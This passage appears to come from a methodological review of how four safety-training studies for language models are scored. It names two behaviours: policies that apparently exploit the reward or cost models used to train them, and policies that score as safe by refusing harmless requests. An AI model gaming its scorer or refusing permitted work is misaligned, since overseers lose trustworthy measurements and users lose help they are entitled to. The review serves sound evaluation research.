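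3. Did the researchers use the scorer to choose checkpoints or settings? The more versions they tried, the more the best score overstates the gain.
4. Did a second scorer or a group of people judge the answers too? Their verdict matters most when the scorer took part in training.
5. Did the test include harmless prompts? Without them, a policy that refuses too much can look safe.

Four studies of safety training give quite different answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RePO, and *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train on two conflicting rewards. Chen and colleagues plot helpfulness against harmlessness, and Pant experiments with a model of 350 million parameters.

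| | Peng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Pant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scorer | First-round Beaver reward and cost models | "Useful" and "harmless" reward models from the Amo project | Unified Beaver reward and cost models | One DeBERTa reward model |
| Did it train the new policy? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same access for all baselines? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints and settings | Different settings for each starting model | Every method scored at step 100 | One constant tuned for each model family | Score cut-offs set after inspecting samples |
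| Second scorer | GPT-4o | None | GPT-5.1 | None |
| Separate harmless prompts? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### RePO: the same Beaver models for training and scoring

Dai and colleagues' training method, Safe RLHF, requires only that a policy's average cost stay below a threshold. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a threshold of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". RePO prevents it with a penalty that counts only the unsafe responses:

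maximise: average of R(x, y) − λ · average of max(C(x, y), 0) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the Beaver reward and C is the Beaver cost. The weight λ grows during training, up to a limit, as long as the policy keeps giving unsafe responses. In the example, the penalty is 2.5λ, so training still pushes the policy to improve.

The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the two-stage method of Wachi and colleagues, using two starting models.

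| Policy | Mean Beaver cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| With Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| With SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| With RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| With Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| With SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
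| With RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO and Safe RLHF trained on the Beaver scores, whereas SACPO learned from preference pairs through DPO, so the Beaver columns favour the first two methods. With Alpaca, Safe RLHF ranks above SACPO by the cost model's scores but below it by GPT-4o's, which suggests that Safe RLHF had exploited the cost model.

The results for separate prompt sets suggest another explanation, that Safe RLHF ranks low with GPT-4o mainly because of its answers to unfamiliar requests, especially those for hateful text. The cost model scored only answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the public release of Dai and colleagues' data. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 of those prompts and 418 from elsewhere. On the 100 shared prompts, it rated 94 per cent of RePO's answers safe, 81 per cent of Safe RLHF's and 69 per cent of SACPO's, which is the same order as the cost model's.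 On the other 418, the shares work out at about 67, 44 and 57 per cent, so RePO still leads overall, although SACPO did better on a set of 40 controversial prompts.

The baselines also received less tuning. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO policies published by other groups. For Llama, they trained SACPO with the settings Wachi and colleagues used on Alpaca, but gave RePO a new learning rate, a new reward scale and a higher limit on λ. In both scorers' results, SACPO improved the Llama model's safety far less than the other two methods did, so its settings may not have suited that model.

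GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first but consider helpfulness and level of detail. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the Llama policies trained with RePO and Safe RLHF each won 42 comparisons. Asking for detail may have helped RePO. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, the Alpaca policy trained with Safe RLHF refused in one sentence, while the RePO policy took well over a hundred words, including a closing notice that a machine-learning model had written the reply.

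The best evidence for RePO's mechanism comes from training runs with five random seeds. When the starting policy already had an average cost below zero, training on the average cost left about a third of the responses in each batch unsafe, while RePO left only a few. The cost model is a suitable scorer here because the claim is about how each method changes the costs. GPT-4o's ratings add fairly good evidence that RePO's answers to risky prompts are safer than the baselines'. But all the evaluation prompts were designed to test safety, so the results can't rule out that RePO also refuses harmless requests.

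### GD2PO: fair access but no outside check

Liu and colleagues also scored their policies with the reward models used to train them, one for usefulness and one for harmlessness. Both reward models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The researchers built on GRPO, which, like its modification Dr.GRPO, trains on each response's advantage over its group's average. A response can be above average on one reward and below average on the other, in which case the two signals partly cancel.

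GD2PO leaves such responses out of the update. Its strict version drops every response whose two advantages have opposite signs. A looser version calculates how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added:

retained signal = |A₁ + A₂| / (|A₁| + |A₂|)

In the safety experiment, the looser version keeps a response if this ratio exceeds 0.8. It would keep a response with advantages of +1 and −0.1, which give 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, but discard one with advantages of +1 and −0.8, which give 0.2/1.8 = 0.11.

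The researchers trained every method with the same two reward models and reported each policy at training step 100 instead of picking each method's best checkpoint. They tested on 8,520 prompts from Anthropic's data, 8,211 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 512 ordinary Alpaca prompts, giving the three sets equal weight in the overall average. With Qwen2.5 7B, the strict version averaged 5.703, compared with 5.600 for the better baseline. With Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 5.808 and 5.760.

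With so many prompts, the choice of prompts adds little uncertainty to these averages, but two training runs of the same method can still produce models with different scores. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs and gave standard deviations in their other experiment, on calling software tools, but gave no standard deviations for the safety experiment. If the overall average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.07, and a difference as large as the Llama gain would not be unusual.

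On the Alpaca prompts, the strict version raised both scores over the better baseline for each starting model. This is some evidence that the models did not simply become less useful by refusing more, but the result was not checked with another scorer. The two reward models may also share errors because they were trained on the same data collection. If both overrate long answers, those answers will get positive advantages from both and pass the filter.

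The experiment therefore supports the claim that filtering out conflicting responses improves optimisation, since it gave slightly higher scores on the training rewards at the same training step. Liu and colleagues describe this as a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but both qualities have been measured only with the reward models used in training.

### Chen and colleagues: a held-out scorer and an uneven second opinion

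All three methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison trained policies on the same preference pairs, without access to the Beaver models' scores. However, the Beaver models had themselves been trained on labels from the same annotators.

The RACO method computes one gradient for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A gradient is the direction in which a loss changes fastest, and training uses it to adjust the policy's weights. When the two gradients conflict, following their weighted sum can improve one quality at the other's expense. RACO adds a correction that favours directions good for both, and limits each quality's part in the correction to the weight the user gave it. A constant c sets the size of the correction. If c is zero, RACO becomes the weighted-sum method, one of its two baselines.

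The researchers tuned c for each family of models, choosing 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base versions of both. Tuning a constant that the baselines lack gives RACO more chances at a good result, unless the baselines' own settings are tuned as thoroughly. On a summarisation task, varying c from 0.35 to 0.45 made little difference, but that range is much narrower than the 0.4 to 0.8 used across models.

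GPT-5.1 served as a second judge. The win rates from its judgments are consistent with a test of 83 prompts with ties counted as half, which gives each rate a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. At least eight of the 24 win rates are more than two standard errors above 50 per cent. But for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct, six of the twelve win rates are below 50 per cent, and the average of the twelve is about 53 per cent. These are the two models for which Chen and colleagues describe RACO as the only method that consistently balances helpfulness and harmlessness.

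The judge put harmlessness first, so its verdict doesn't contradict the plots. RACO still usually reaches a better combination of Beaver scores than two methods trained on the same labels. GPT-5.1 also generally preferred RACO's answers with the other two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B-Base. The prompts came from a safety dataset, so this comparison doesn't test over-refusal either.

### Pant: one reward model for both qualities

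Pant compared a base model with three trained versions. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers, one with DPO, and one with SFT followed by DPO. Pant did not use the DeBERTa reward model to train these versions, but it had learned from the same Anthropic comparisons as they had.

Both measures used the same reward scale. An answer to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. Pant set these cut-offs after inspecting a range of scores. He also noticed that the base model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant answers, which tend to score very low. An empty answer to a question about murder is harmless, but it would count as harmful if it scored −4. The harmlessness rate therefore depends partly on whether the model can write a sensible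 reply.

| Version | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Mean score on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | −3.58 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | −3.68 |

According to the abstract, the combined training beats every other version on all metrics, but in the table SFT alone has a higher harmlessness rate. The combined version also has the lowest mean score on harmful prompts, below even the base model. With 50 prompts in each test, a difference between two harmlessness rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so none of these differences is reliable.

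The gain in helpfulness is much clearer. The combined version's 66 per cent is nearly five standard errors above the base model's 22, so the training raised the share of answers that this reward model scores above −2. We can't tell from this experiment whether SFT is better than DPO, because limited computing power restricted DPO to one pass through the data and to training a small set of added weights, while SFT ran for two passes.

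### When many papers share a scorer

A shared scorer can let readers compare a new method with earlier results without rerunning every experiment, but using the "Beaver" models isn't enough to make results comparable. Peng and colleagues report a mean Beaver cost of 6.24 for Alpaca, while Duan and colleagues report 1.36. The two groups may have used different versions, prompts or ways of generating answers, any of which could make the numbers impossible to compare directly.

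Papers that share a scorer also keep using its labellers' standards. The Beaver models learned what 70 workers at one firm marked as harmful in 2023. A policy that avoids a kind of harm those workers didn't recognise won't score higher for it.

A new scorer may still apply the same standard as the one it replaces. The Amo reward models, for example, are separate from the Beaver models but were trained on the same preference data. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) compares candidate safety scorers by their accuracy on BeaverTails labels and finds large differences, with smaller models often unreliable. Some of those models are probably poor judges of harm, but this test would also lower the score of a model that disagreed with the original annotators for good reasons. The old labels can therefore influence which new scorers researchers adopt.

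A public scorer also gives an advantage to methods that can train on it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, and the Beaver models are free to download, so researchers can optimise a policy directly against the models that will score it. A method that learns from human preference pairs can't do this. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed errors, optimising the oracle itself made the measured gain 1.5 times the real one. If the errors in the method trained on human pairs are unrelated to the oracle's, its measured gain is about right. Researchers who compare the two methods by the oracle's score could therefore come to prefer reinforcement learning even where its answers are no better.

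Repeated tuning can also inflate a reported gain, even if nobody trains on the scorer. Suppose a researcher has ten equally good checkpoints whose oracle scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the best score will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent gain of about 0.31. With a hundred checkpoints, the apparent gain is about 0.50. If the baseline is a single, equally good checkpoint, the new method will appear to lead by that amount on average. If the researcher also picks the baseline as the best of the same number of checkpoints, and their scores vary as much, the two gains cancel on average.

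The remedy depends on why the scores vary. If each response's score has a standard deviation of 4.5, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.2 from the choice of prompts alone. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would remove a false gain from this source, on average. But if the checkpoint scored well because it apologises more and the oracle scores apologies highly, its lead would persist on new prompts. Detecting that bias would require people or a scorer that doesn't share it.

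The same selection can happen across papers. Ten groups may each try ten versions of a method, and those that fail to beat the published score may not publish. Even if every group followed its own rules carefully, the best published results would still be partly due to luck or a good fit to what the scorer rewards.

### Keeping a fixed scorer and limiting the damage

If every paper used a new scorer, readers couldn't tell whether scores had risen because policies improved or because the new scorer gives higher scores. Researchers could also choose whichever scorer made their method look best. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the measured difference between them varies across five plausible scorers with a standard deviation of 0.2. Choosing the most favourable scorer would produce an apparent lead of about 0.23, close to what choosing among ten checkpoints produces. A fixed scorer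 removes that choice, and its faults become better known with use. For example, a reader who knows that the Beaver cost model scores refusals favourably can look for a count of refusals on harmless prompts.

It makes sense to keep the old scorer and add a second one that is not used for training or choosing settings. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, follows this practice. Its oracle judges are large language models that the researchers used only for evaluation. For each query, one judge scores the answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The study reports the average change and also the share of cases that got worse, which an average can hide.

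The study also measures how many of the cases where the training reward rose involve reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited a flaw in how the reward is calculated. A paper like Liu and colleagues' could do the same by having people or an unrelated scorer compare the old and new answers to prompts where its reward models preferred the new one. If these judges often preferred the old answer, much of the gain would probably come from the reward models' errors.

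Researchers should choose the checkpoint by a rule set in advance, such as a fixed training step or the best result on a separate set of prompts. They should give each baseline the same number of attempts and tune it again when the starting model changes. If one method trains on the scorer and another cannot, they should compare the two using a scorer that neither has used.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that reports on reward hacking state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. The first two apply to any reported gain, because a thousand answers from one trained policy still come from a single training run. Another of the survey's questions is whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. If an oracle gives long refusals higher scores, researchers could shorten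 the refusals without changing their meaning and score them again.

A paper should also give the scorer's exact version, the starting model's scores, the results on harmless prompts, and a human audit of a random sample of answers from each policy. Before replacing an outdated scorer, researchers can score the same policies with both the old and new scorers so that readers can see which earlier rankings still hold.
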